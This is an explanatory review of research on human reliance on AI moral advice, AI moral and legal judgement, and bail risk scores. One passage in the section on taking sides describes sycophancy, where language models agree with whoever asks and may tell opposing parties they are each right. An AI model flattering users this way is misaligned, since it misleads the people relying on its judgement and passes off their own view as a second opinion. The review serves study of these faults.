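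The third experiment, with 197 people, reversed the order for half of them. Those who started with the AI got 37 percent of the misleading images wrong while they had it and 33 percent wrong after it was removed, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who started alone got only 7 percent wrong, so they clearly knew how to do the task, but this practice gave them no visible protection once the AI began to advise them, and their error rate rose to 37 percent.

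In these experiments, the unaided phase came immediately after the assisted one, the disease was fictitious, and nobody told participants which of their answers were wrong. In real work, colleagues or later events might correct an acquired bias, or it might fade. In their 2026 follow-up, Vicente and Matute found that warnings about AI errors reduced the bias, though people who had worked with the AI still made more mistakes than people who had not. They also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions, apparently because they had intuitively learned the model's criteria. If the model is good, this could improve their decisions.

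## How people rate and follow moral advice from AI

Moral questions seldom have an agreed right answer, so researchers usually can't count the mistakes people adopt from an AI, as they could with the invented tissue samples. Instead, they have studied how highly people rate an AI system's moral advice and how much it changes their minds. People tend to rate the advice highly when they don't know its source, and it influences them even when they do, although many say beforehand that they would rather ask a human.

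### The moral Turing test

In a Turing test, a computer passes if human judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In 2000, Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the answers are about right and wrong. But a machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than people do. So they also proposed a comparative version, where judges choose the morally better answers and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

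Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran modified forms of both tests on OpenAI's LLM GPT-4. They used ten short scenarios. In five, someone harms another person or an animal, or does serious damage, for instance by robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to pay for drugs. In the other five, someone only breaks a convention, for instance by wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Students in an introductory philosophy course had explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers picked the best answers. GPT-4 answered the same questions in at most 600 characters, and the researchers kept its first attempt.

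A sample chosen to resemble the US adult population then read the ten pairs side by side. (The sample is 299 people in the abstract and 286 in the analysis.) Nobody told them that a computer had written half of the answers, and only seven guessed it. For each pair, they answered ten questions about which writer seemed more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent and so on, with the option of no preference. Scores on each question could range from −10, for choosing the computer in every pair, to +10, for choosing the student in every pair.

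GPT-4 came out ahead on seven of the ten questions, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. Participants also agreed with it more. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The effect size was r = −0.64, which counts as large, but it mostly reflects how consistently people favoured GPT-4 rather than how strongly. The median overall score was −1.4, which is what someone would get by preferring GPT-4 in about four pairs and the student in two or three. The lead was widest for intelligence, with a median of −3.

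Then the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and asked people to identify it. They were right about 71 percent of the time on average (r = −0.74), so GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Asked how they could tell, 70 percent selected word choice, 70 percent length and 58 percent how emotional the explanation was. In their own words, 68 percent said at least once that the computer's answer was more rational or less emotional. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised the machine by the quality of its reasoning. That is possible, but GPT-4's answers were also about 80 characters longer on average, and people gave these explanations only after they knew a machine was involved. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a peer-reviewed reply, attributes the high ratings to style.

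### Against a professional ethicist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist, is a more demanding benchmark than a few sentences from a first-year student. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from his column. In one, a 44-year-old man has for years hidden from his spouse, a hard-working doctor, that he lives on a trust fund paying 25,000 dollars a month. GPT-4 leaned towards advising him to tell the truth, partly because the spouse might have chosen to work less had they known.

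This study handled style more carefully. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and adjusted their instructions until its replies matched his in length and paragraph structure. All 20 columns appeared after the model's training ended, so it couldn't have learned his answers. The raters were 100 people recruited online, a class of business students at the Wharton School, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Comments from the students and experts suggest that most had worked out the study's design by the end, though they said they couldn't tell whose advice was whose.

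The peer-reviewed version, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), reports no significant difference in usefulness. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale, with a range of uncertainty from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 higher, so it is unlikely that these raters found Appiah's advice much more useful. When other raters had to choose between the two answers, online participants chose GPT-4's 60 percent of the time, students 51 percent and experts 55 percent. The expert figure comes from only 11 people, so the true rate at which experts prefer GPT-4's answers could plausibly be anywhere from about one in three to three in four.

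*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger result with a later model, GPT-4o. In the study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the same column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and nuance was the only measure without a significant difference. In a companion study, GPT's moral explanations also scored slightly higher than ordinary people's. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with some of the 50 columns. That data may therefore have included a few of Appiah's answers.

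### When raters know, or think they know

The people who gave these ratings weren't told the source of the advice. Meincke and colleagues tested the effect of labeling the source in a further experiment with 642 people. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27 percent of cases. A second group read both pieces of advice, each labeled with its true source, and preferred the AI's in 47 percent of cases. A third group read the same texts without labels and preferred the AI's in 54 percent.

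Part of the rise from 27 to 47 percent may come from the wording of the question rather than from reading the advice, as the researchers acknowledge. The first group said whom they would rather hear from, while the other two said which text was more useful. The comparison between 47 and 54 percent is cleaner because only the labels differed, and naming the machine lowered its share by about seven percentage points. In four of the 20 dilemmas, reading the advice made people less favorable to the AI. These were fairly unemotional problems, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had said plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

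People's guesses about the source also seem to affect whether they agree with moral advice. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) showed 230 people judgements and justifications from humans and from older GPT-3.5 models, and told them that the set included both. Participants preferred the machines' justifications in the most emotionally charged dilemmas, but agreed less with any answer they believed a machine had written. This doesn't prove that suspicion lowered their agreement, since disliking an answer may lead people to attribute it to a machine. The Wharton experiment provides better evidence because it assigned the labels at random, and its results point to a modest penalty for the AI label.

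### What a high rating measures

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to the whole method in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He says Appiah may think hard about an answer that a hurried reader finds difficult to accept, and he sees no reason to trust the average verdict of crowd workers over Appiah's own. Terwiesch concedes in the same article that good advice is hard to separate from persuasive delivery.

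Terwiesch and Meincke argue that most ethical dilemmas have no single best solution, so the sensible measure of advice is how useful it seems to the person facing the dilemma. Nobody has a better test for human advisers. Appiah's advice can't be checked against a list of correct answers either, and his standing rests on readers and colleagues who find his reasoning good. Anyone who accepts their approval as evidence of his expertise can't simply dismiss similar approval of GPT-4's reasoning.

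This is a fair reply to someone who claims that Appiah is obviously the better adviser, but the ratings don't measure moral judgement. The raters only imagined having the problem, and they scored the advice before anyone had acted on it. They also couldn't check its factual claims. In the column that served as GPT-4's style sample, Appiah consulted a scholar about whether Jewish law lets parents disinherit a child who has left the faith. A made-up account of that law could have seemed just as good to the online raters, who spent about three minutes on each dilemma.

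Advice can also be tested for consistency, even when nobody knows the right answer. An adviser who recommends opposite things in the same situation, depending on how somebody phrases the question, has a fault whichever recommendation is correct. Blind ratings can't detect it if the researchers collect one answer per dilemma, as both Aharoni and colleagues and the Wharton team did. (Errors in the models' own moral judgements are a separate subject.)

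### Advice that pointed both ways

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this two weeks after its release, wording the question in several ways and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them alongside a trolley problem, the standard dilemma of this kind in moral philosophy. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path.

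In both versions, participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if the advice favoured it. In the bridge version, the majority judgment changed with the advice. The advice had a similar effect whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", although in the bridge version the effect was slightly stronger with the human label, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

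The participants didn't notice how much the advice had influenced them. Eighty percent said they would have judged the same way without it, but only 67 percent thought this was true of the other participants. The judgements people said they would have made alone still differed between groups according to the advice they had read, so they had not been able to set it aside.

The design has two weaknesses. First, the researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. That makes sense for a study of attentive readers, but people who skim may be less affected. Second, everyone received advice, so the experiment measures how the two advised groups differed but not what people would have thought without advice.

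Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT corrupts moral judgement. "Corrupts" is a strong word for influence on questions where philosophers disagree, but the researchers have more support for it than most studies of moral advice could offer. If an adviser's verdict on one question depends on the wording, the verdict carries almost no information and deserves almost no weight. The arguments might still deserve some weight, though they thought them well phrased but not very deep. Participants couldn't have known any of this, since each saw only one answer. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that a later version's advice on two famous dilemmas was closer to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences, than an earlier version's.

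### Deferring or being convinced

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested advice on everyday conflicts, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for 200 dollars after finding a buyer who would pay 300. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the generous one. Participants in Britain read one set, attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher named Frederick Shields, and marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do. Answers shifted by about 13 points depending on which option the advice favoured. The attribution made no clear difference to this shift, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

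A second experiment tested whether people would be less influenced by an adviser that had given them bad advice. Participants put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. For example, the useless version advised one person with idle teammates to hold daily group interpretive dance sessions and get three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version as terrible. But when AdviceAI then gave its view on a dilemma they had already judged, they shifted their judgments just as much as those who had used the helpful version.

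The average change was 18.5 points out of 100. This probably exaggerates the usual effect of such advice, because the researchers chose the two dilemmas in which the advice had already worked well in the first experiment. The average also counts changes in either direction, and nobody answered twice without advice for comparison, so some of the change is ordinary wavering.

In a third experiment, Landes and colleagues tested whether people weigh an LLM's arguments by having it support its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation alone, while absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. The researchers conclude that people check whether an answer looks good enough and follow it if nothing is glaringly wrong. A recommendation without reasons might also prompt people to think of their own, which wouldn't be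 deference. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that an LLM's explanations make its moral advice safer to follow.

### A counterargument read aloud

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), by Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, tested how people respond when ChatGPT argues against their moral judgments. In Japan, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over judged the two trolley problems on a six-point scale. An experimenter then reminded each person of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against it. The participant read the argument aloud and judged again.

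In the switch version, 42 of the 130 people (32 percent) changed sides, and in the bridge version 48 (37 percent) did. The rates were 39 and 41 percent among older participants and 23 and 32 percent among students, but that age difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In the switch version, though, older adults shifted their ratings significantly further than students. In the bridge version, people who changed sides scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who didn't. Few of the older people had used an LLM before, so novelty may explain part of the age difference.

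Neither general trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who would yield to the AI's advice. Similarly, in the West Point experiment, attitudes to AI didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. People yielded more often when they had found the judgement difficult and, in the switch version, when they had been less confident in it, which is reasonable on a hard question.

It is unclear how much of this change the machine caused. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that no group heard the same counterargument from a person. There was also no group that answered twice without hearing a counterargument. Reading an objection aloud in front of an experimenter is a fairly strong prompt to reconsider, and a move of one step on the scale, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", counted as a reversal. The researchers compare their rates with the usual finding that people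 give advice a weight of 20 to 30 percent, but the figures aren't comparable because weight of advice measures how far people move, not how many change sides.

### How long the shifts last

The experiments described so far measured people's judgements minutes after they received the advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, gave military cadets written advice from AI systems on a moral dilemma and also found that their judgements could be swayed. It left to future work whether people who get such advice repeatedly would come to adopt the adviser's outlook.

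Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules (deontology) and the other from overall consequences (utilitarianism). At the start of the study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each of them discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots, in two or three exchanges on average, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

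In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, and in the other ten the harm isn't worth it. Someone who only follows rules against harm will reject the act in all 20, while someone who only counts consequences will reject it in the ten where it doesn't pay. From each person's answers the method estimates two separate scores:

utilitarian score (U) = share of acts rejected when harm doesn't pay − share rejected when it does

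deontological score = share of acts rejected when harm does pay / (1 − U)

A person who rejects nine out of ten harmful acts when the harm doesn't bring a greater benefit, and five out of ten when it does, has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. One score can rise without the other changing. The rule-based chatbot raised only people's deontological scores, and the consequence-based one raised only their utilitarian scores.

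Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological gap had shrunk by about two-fifths and the utilitarian gap by about a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. The remaining gaps were still considerable for a single session with a chatbot.

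It is less certain whether people's moral outlook had changed, because they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and some may just have remembered what they decided after the discussion. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, offers some evidence that the influence spreads to other questions. Right after the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The researchers estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by raising deontological scores, made people less willing to vote for each of the 11. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect on any of them. These estimates come from a mediation analysis, which measures only the influence that runs through the deontological score, so they don't establish that overall support for the policies fell.

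The longest follow-up in any of these moral experiments is two weeks. Landes and colleagues cite a longer one on factual beliefs, by Costello and colleagues, in which short exchanges with an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent on average. The reduction had not changed significantly two months later.

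## Where machine moral judgement falls short

The effects of moral advice can last for weeks, so its quality matters. Someone who trusts a machine's moral judgement probably expects it to give the same verdict however a question is worded, and to treat people alike whoever they are. It should also notice the facts that matter and weigh them sensibly, and the reasons it gives should be the ones that produced the verdict. People often fail these tests too, so it is fairer to compare machines with people than with an ideal judge. Findings also depend on which model researchers tested, because at least one fault in models from early 2025 had disappeared from the best models by the end of that year.

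### One question in two wordings

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared LLMs with people on realistic dilemmas. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people chosen to represent the US population, and to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. When a moral rule conflicted with a weighing of costs and benefits, the models usually recommended doing nothing. People also tend to prefer inaction, a tendency called omission bias, but the models' bias was stronger.

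A second study, with 490 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the wording of a question could change the verdict even when the act was the same. People showed no such tendency, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

An invented case shows how the two biases differ. A doctor suspects that a patient's son is stealing from the patient, who has begged the doctor to tell nobody. One user asks a chatbot, "Should the doctor report the son?" Another asks, "Should the doctor keep quiet?" The doctor's options are the same in both, so an adviser who answers "no" to the first question should answer "yes" to the second. A model with a bias towards "no" may answer "no" to both, advising the first user that the doctor should keep quiet and the second that the doctor should report. Suppose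 it recommends reporting in 30 of 100 conversations with the first wording and 60 of 100 with the second. The wording alone then accounts for a difference of 30 percentage points.

Detecting omission bias requires a different comparison. Suppose the hospital's software has already drafted the report and will send it at midnight unless the doctor cancels it, so the doctor must now act to stay silent. A model biased towards inaction will tend to recommend silence in the original case and letting the report be sent in this one, although the son, the patient and the evidence are the same.

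Omission bias has a possible defence that the bias towards "no" lacks. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a lean towards inaction could reflect a respectable moral view. It has a practical drawback, though, because it favours whatever arrangement is already in place. A caseworker who asks whether to remove a child from a home and one who asks whether to return a child to the same home might both be told to leave things as they are.

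Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about LLMs' moral preferences were invalid because the way researchers presented the options had distorted the answers. Still, GPT-4o's results suggest that the bias towards "no", at least, is not inherent in LLMs.

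### Two patients and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined how nine models from 2024 and early 2025 handle facts that might be relevant to a moral judgement, unlike differences in wording. In each scenario, two patients need the only available kidney and the model has to choose between them.

The first experiment described patients by their age, how much they drank and how many family members depended on them. In nine of the 14 scenarios, the patients differed in only one of these facts. Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

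The models had more trouble combining the facts. A second experiment used eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers compared the models' choices on all 28 possible pairs with those of 289 people. People cared most about age, but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and also had cancer in remission. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

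The models rank patients much as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match. DeepSeek would give a kidney to a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day and has had cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks. Llama would choose a 70-year-old with cancer over an otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily. A hospital's answer would therefore depend on which model it had bought, and no further fact about the patients' health could change it.

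In another set of scenarios, some choices were easy because one patient was better placed in every respect. More than 90 percent of people typically agreed on these, and the models agreed with them. On scenarios designed to divide people, most of the models often chose the patient whom the majority had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less weight to time on the waiting list. This doesn't make the models wrong, since a majority of survey respondents can be mistaken about what is right, and real transplant rules also involve medical matching and logistics. But a model's agreement with someone on easy cases is little evidence of how it will decide hard ones.

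### The coin that models rarely flip

In the kidney scenarios, people disagreed with each other much more than each model's answers varied when it was asked repeatedly. Across the first 14 scenarios, about 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority. Each model answered all 14 scenarios 60 times, and Llama 3.3 departed from its usual choice in only about two of its 840 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku varied most, at about 6 percent.

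This comparison is a little unfair, since one person who answered the same question 60 times would presumably repeat herself too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that an institution would consult the same model repeatedly, so the model's tendencies would determine the outcome of every case. Unlike a single model, a population of doctors would bring some of the public's disagreement to the work.

The better evidence on indecision comes from a version with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose the coin at similar rates across all the scenarios. The models almost never chose it, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still chose it much less often than people. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". This changed how often some models were indecisive, but indecision remained rare.

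Hesitation can take other forms, however. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet occasionally replied to a dilemma that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers sent a standard follow-up message to get a choice. Such a disclaimer isn't much use to a doctor choosing between two patients, because it applies equally to every moral question. A suggestion to flip a coin would show her that these two are hard to separate. Without such a signal, firm answers to close and easy cases look the same, and she can't tell which cases need more thought.

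Further training helped with part of this. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The most improved, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 77 percent of the choices, up from 58 percent. With coin flips included, its accuracy rose from 45 to 66 percent. The models also began to choose the coin roughly as often as people did, but usually in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped.

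### Taking sides

An impartial verdict doesn't depend on who the people involved are, unless that is relevant. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine popular LLMs, using dilemmas in which the people differed in protected attributes, the characteristics that discrimination law covers. Every model showed significant biases. Which groups were favoured depended on the model and the dilemma, and the open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly. An official who expects an adviser with no preference would be mistaken whichever group the model favours, even if some readers find a preference for marginalised groups more acceptable than its opposite.

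LLMs can also favour the user, because they tend to agree with whoever is asking. This is called sycophancy. Training on people's ratings may encourage it, since people may well give higher ratings to answers that take their side. If a landlord and a tenant each describe the same quarrel to the same chatbot, it could tell both that they are right. For a judge or caseworker the risk is subtler, because her question often reveals the answer she already favours. If the chatbot agrees, she may treat its answer as a second opinion when it largely repeats her own.

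A simple check is to describe the same facts from each side, or to mention opposite hunches in two separate conversations, and see whether the verdict changes. The kidney scenarios used only neutral descriptions of the patients, so they did not test this and may make the models look more even-handed than they would be with a user who plainly wants one answer. Models don't yield to every kind of pressure, though. One legal experiment found GPT-4o surprisingly hard to sway.

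### A war crimes appeal

For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided for an earlier study, Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). The appeal was based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn had varied the details between judges. The defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no legal relevance, and a precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it.

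Law professors predicted that the precedent would have the stronger effect. It had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The precedent was deliberately weak, and with only 31 judges across four versions of the case, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the judges differed sharply from the 91 students at elite US law schools who decided the same appeal in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). The students followed the law rather than their sympathies.

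GPT-4o decided as the students had. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Posner and Saran then tried to make it decide more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

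There is a good case for following rules strictly. Two defendants who did the same thing should get the same ruling, even if one is more likeable. People can also plan their lives better if courts follow the rules they announce. The counterargument is that no rule fits every case, so a judge sometimes has to depart from one to avoid an injustice. An adviser that never departs from a rule would then fail in the cases where people most need judgement. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that mental shortcuts serve people well in many situations, so choosing which ones a model should keep is itself an ethical decision.

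Posner and Saran lean towards calling GPT-4o's resemblance to students a defect. In their summary, which Claude wrote and they lightly edited, the reason given is that experienced judges are generally better at the job than students. But judges may be better overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. The experiment can't settle this, because nobody knows which rulings were just. The summary suggests that AI might suit cases where emotion could cloud a judge's view, though Posner and Saran add in brackets that they doubt there are many. In the paper itself, they say that whether the model was the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions in legal philosophy.

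### Which state's law?

Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested a newer model on a drier question. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in a car accident case. Half worked under Wyoming's firm rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. The others worked under South Dakota's looser standard, which uses the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic.

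The judges reached the legally correct answer 52 percent of the time, close to chance, while GPT-5 did so every time. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that, among the other models tested, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50 percent, Llama 4 Maverick 75, o4-mini 79 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, matched GPT-5's perfect score. All of these models came out in 2025, so this fault shrank quickly.

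Sympathy made no difference to GPT-5 and no detectable difference to the judges. This result counts against the impression, which the war crimes experiment could leave, that judges always side with the people they like.

A perfect score here does not establish good moral judgement. The question was mostly technical, and where the standard applied, "correct" meant agreeing with the researchers' reading of it. Posner and Saran also suggest that some judges may have used the freedom a standard allows to avoid a result they considered wrong. The models may also have seen the original study, which appeared in 2022, in their training data.

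Applying a rule is also only part of a judge's work. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model, Bielik, on the exam that qualifies lawyers to decide public procurement disputes in Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the practical part, in which candidates write a judgment on a set of facts. The models cited provisions incorrectly and argued weakly. Other LLMs also graded the answers, and their grades often differed from those of the official examiners. GPT-4.1 was among the weakest models on the accident case, so newer models might well pass the exam.

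### Are models already more consistent than people?

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude models and 123 retired judges set in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. They were also closer, on average, to the judges' mean sentence than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that models, with suitable instructions, can sentence more accurately than people.

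When 123 judges read the same file and impose different sentences, a defendant's years in prison depend partly on which judge hears the case. That is unjust, and critics who mention only the models' faults tend to overlook it. A court system that used one model everywhere would remove most of that variation.

The claim about accuracy is weaker. Suppose three judges give sentences of four, six and eight years. Their mean is six years, and they differ from it by 1.3 years on average. A model that always recommends seven years differs by one year, so it scores better than the judges do on average, even though one judge matched the mean exactly. Any adviser that stays near the middle will score well on this measure. The mean is also a poor guide to justice if the judges share a bias, because a model that copied their average would copy the bias.

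Consistency on identical files is also weak evidence of consistency on files that differ only in wording. The GPT-5 result and the "(A)" and "(B)" result could both be true of the same model if rewording matters less when a clear rule settles the answer. Some judges and legal scholars hope that LLMs can make rulings more objective by supplying evidence of what legal texts mean to ordinary people. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, consider this a false promise. When an answer depends on how the question is phrased, a judge can still choose the answer by choosing the phrasing, and the result will look less like her own choice than it is.

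Consistency also has a drawback. One judge's odd view about drinkers affects the people who appear before her. If every hospital or court used the same model, an odd view would affect everyone, and no colleague would reach a different result that might draw attention to it.

### Reasons and accountability

Posner doubts that a model's stated reasons explain its decisions. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said of AI systems that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". The war crimes experiment raises the same doubt about people. In their written reasons, the federal judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's personal traits, although those traits were what had measurably affected their decisions.

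Developers could fix many of these faults. They can train out a preference for answering "no", reduce bias between groups and improve legal accuracy, and they may eventually find ways to check whether a model's stated reason affected its answer. Other objections would remain even if a model made no mistakes.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it could accurately predict what a good human judge would decide, because its predictions would rest on correlations with features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Similarly, a court clerk might predict a judge's rulings well by noticing that she nearly always rules for the side with the shorter brief, but no losing party would accept the length of the brief as a reason. A sceptic could reply that a system which also got strange new cases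 right would be unlikely to rely on such superficial patterns. That reply has some force as a defence of the system's accuracy, but it doesn't give the losing party a reason for the decision.

According to Legal Theory Blog's *Polenberg on Artificial Intelligence and Legal Attribution* (2026), the lawyer Jon Polenberg argues that law can't treat an AI output as a judgement unless it is somebody's judgement. Law can hold a user, designer or institution responsible for the consequences, but he thinks this doesn't settle whose judgement the output is. A judge's signature doesn't always settle it either, because if she accepted the recommendation without thinking it through, her signature shows who is responsible but not that anyone exercised judgement.

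Eric Alston and William Lehr are more concerned with cases that past decisions can't settle. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), they identify three kinds: cases where technology or society has produced facts that no one anticipated when the law was made, cases where the legal standard doesn't determine whether the facts meet it, and cases where a judge has to weigh values that have no common measure. In their view, such cases depend on human values that people still dispute and renegotiate. A very capable model might propose an excellent answer, but it would still be odd for a community to let a system that has no part in its life renegotiate its values.

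Posner similarly prefers a human for close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A judge can face questions at a hearing, criticism in the press and reversal on appeal, and she has to live among the people her rulings affect. This gives the people who lose someone to hold to account, though it doesn't make her more accurate on a given day. Such accountability matters most when the arguments are evenly balanced and accuracy is little help in choosing between them.

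Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, having a human consult the algorithm's recommendation but keep the final say closed at least part of this gap. However, a procedure can seem fair without being legitimate. If the human approves every recommendation, the procedure may reassure people without giving them the independent judgement they think they are getting.

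## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

In many American courts, a formula recommends whether to release someone before trial, and a judge decides. Courts record both the recommendation and the decision, so researchers can check how often judges follow the formula. In one Wisconsin county, researchers also withheld the recommendation in a random half of cases. Judges often override these formulas, though not always wisely.

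### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The best-studied instrument for bail is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how a court uses it. Staff look up nine factors, mostly previous convictions and missed court dates, along with the person's age. Race and gender are not among them. A formula gives points for each factor and converts the totals into two grades from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

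Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the developers derived the points from a dataset of 750,000 observations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, adds that the developers seem to have rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier. A clerk could calculate a score by hand.

As an example with invented weights, suppose a formula adds 4 points for being under 25, 5 for a pending charge, 2 for each previous conviction and 3 for each court date missed in the past two years. A 24-year-old with a pending charge, two convictions and one missed date has 4 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 16 points. Suppose also that 12 to 15 points is a grade of 4, 16 to 18 is a grade of 5, and anything higher is a grade of 6. He gets a 5. With one more missed date, he would have got a 6. If police had arrested him a day after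 his 25th birthday, he would have had 12 points and got a 4.

A risk score is a prediction, and a separate step turns it into a recommendation. For the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), that step also depends on the court's resources and how much risk the community will tolerate, so two counties could give the same defendant the same score and opposite recommendations. A judge who treats "cash bail recommended" as a statistical finding overlooks that it also reflects county policy.

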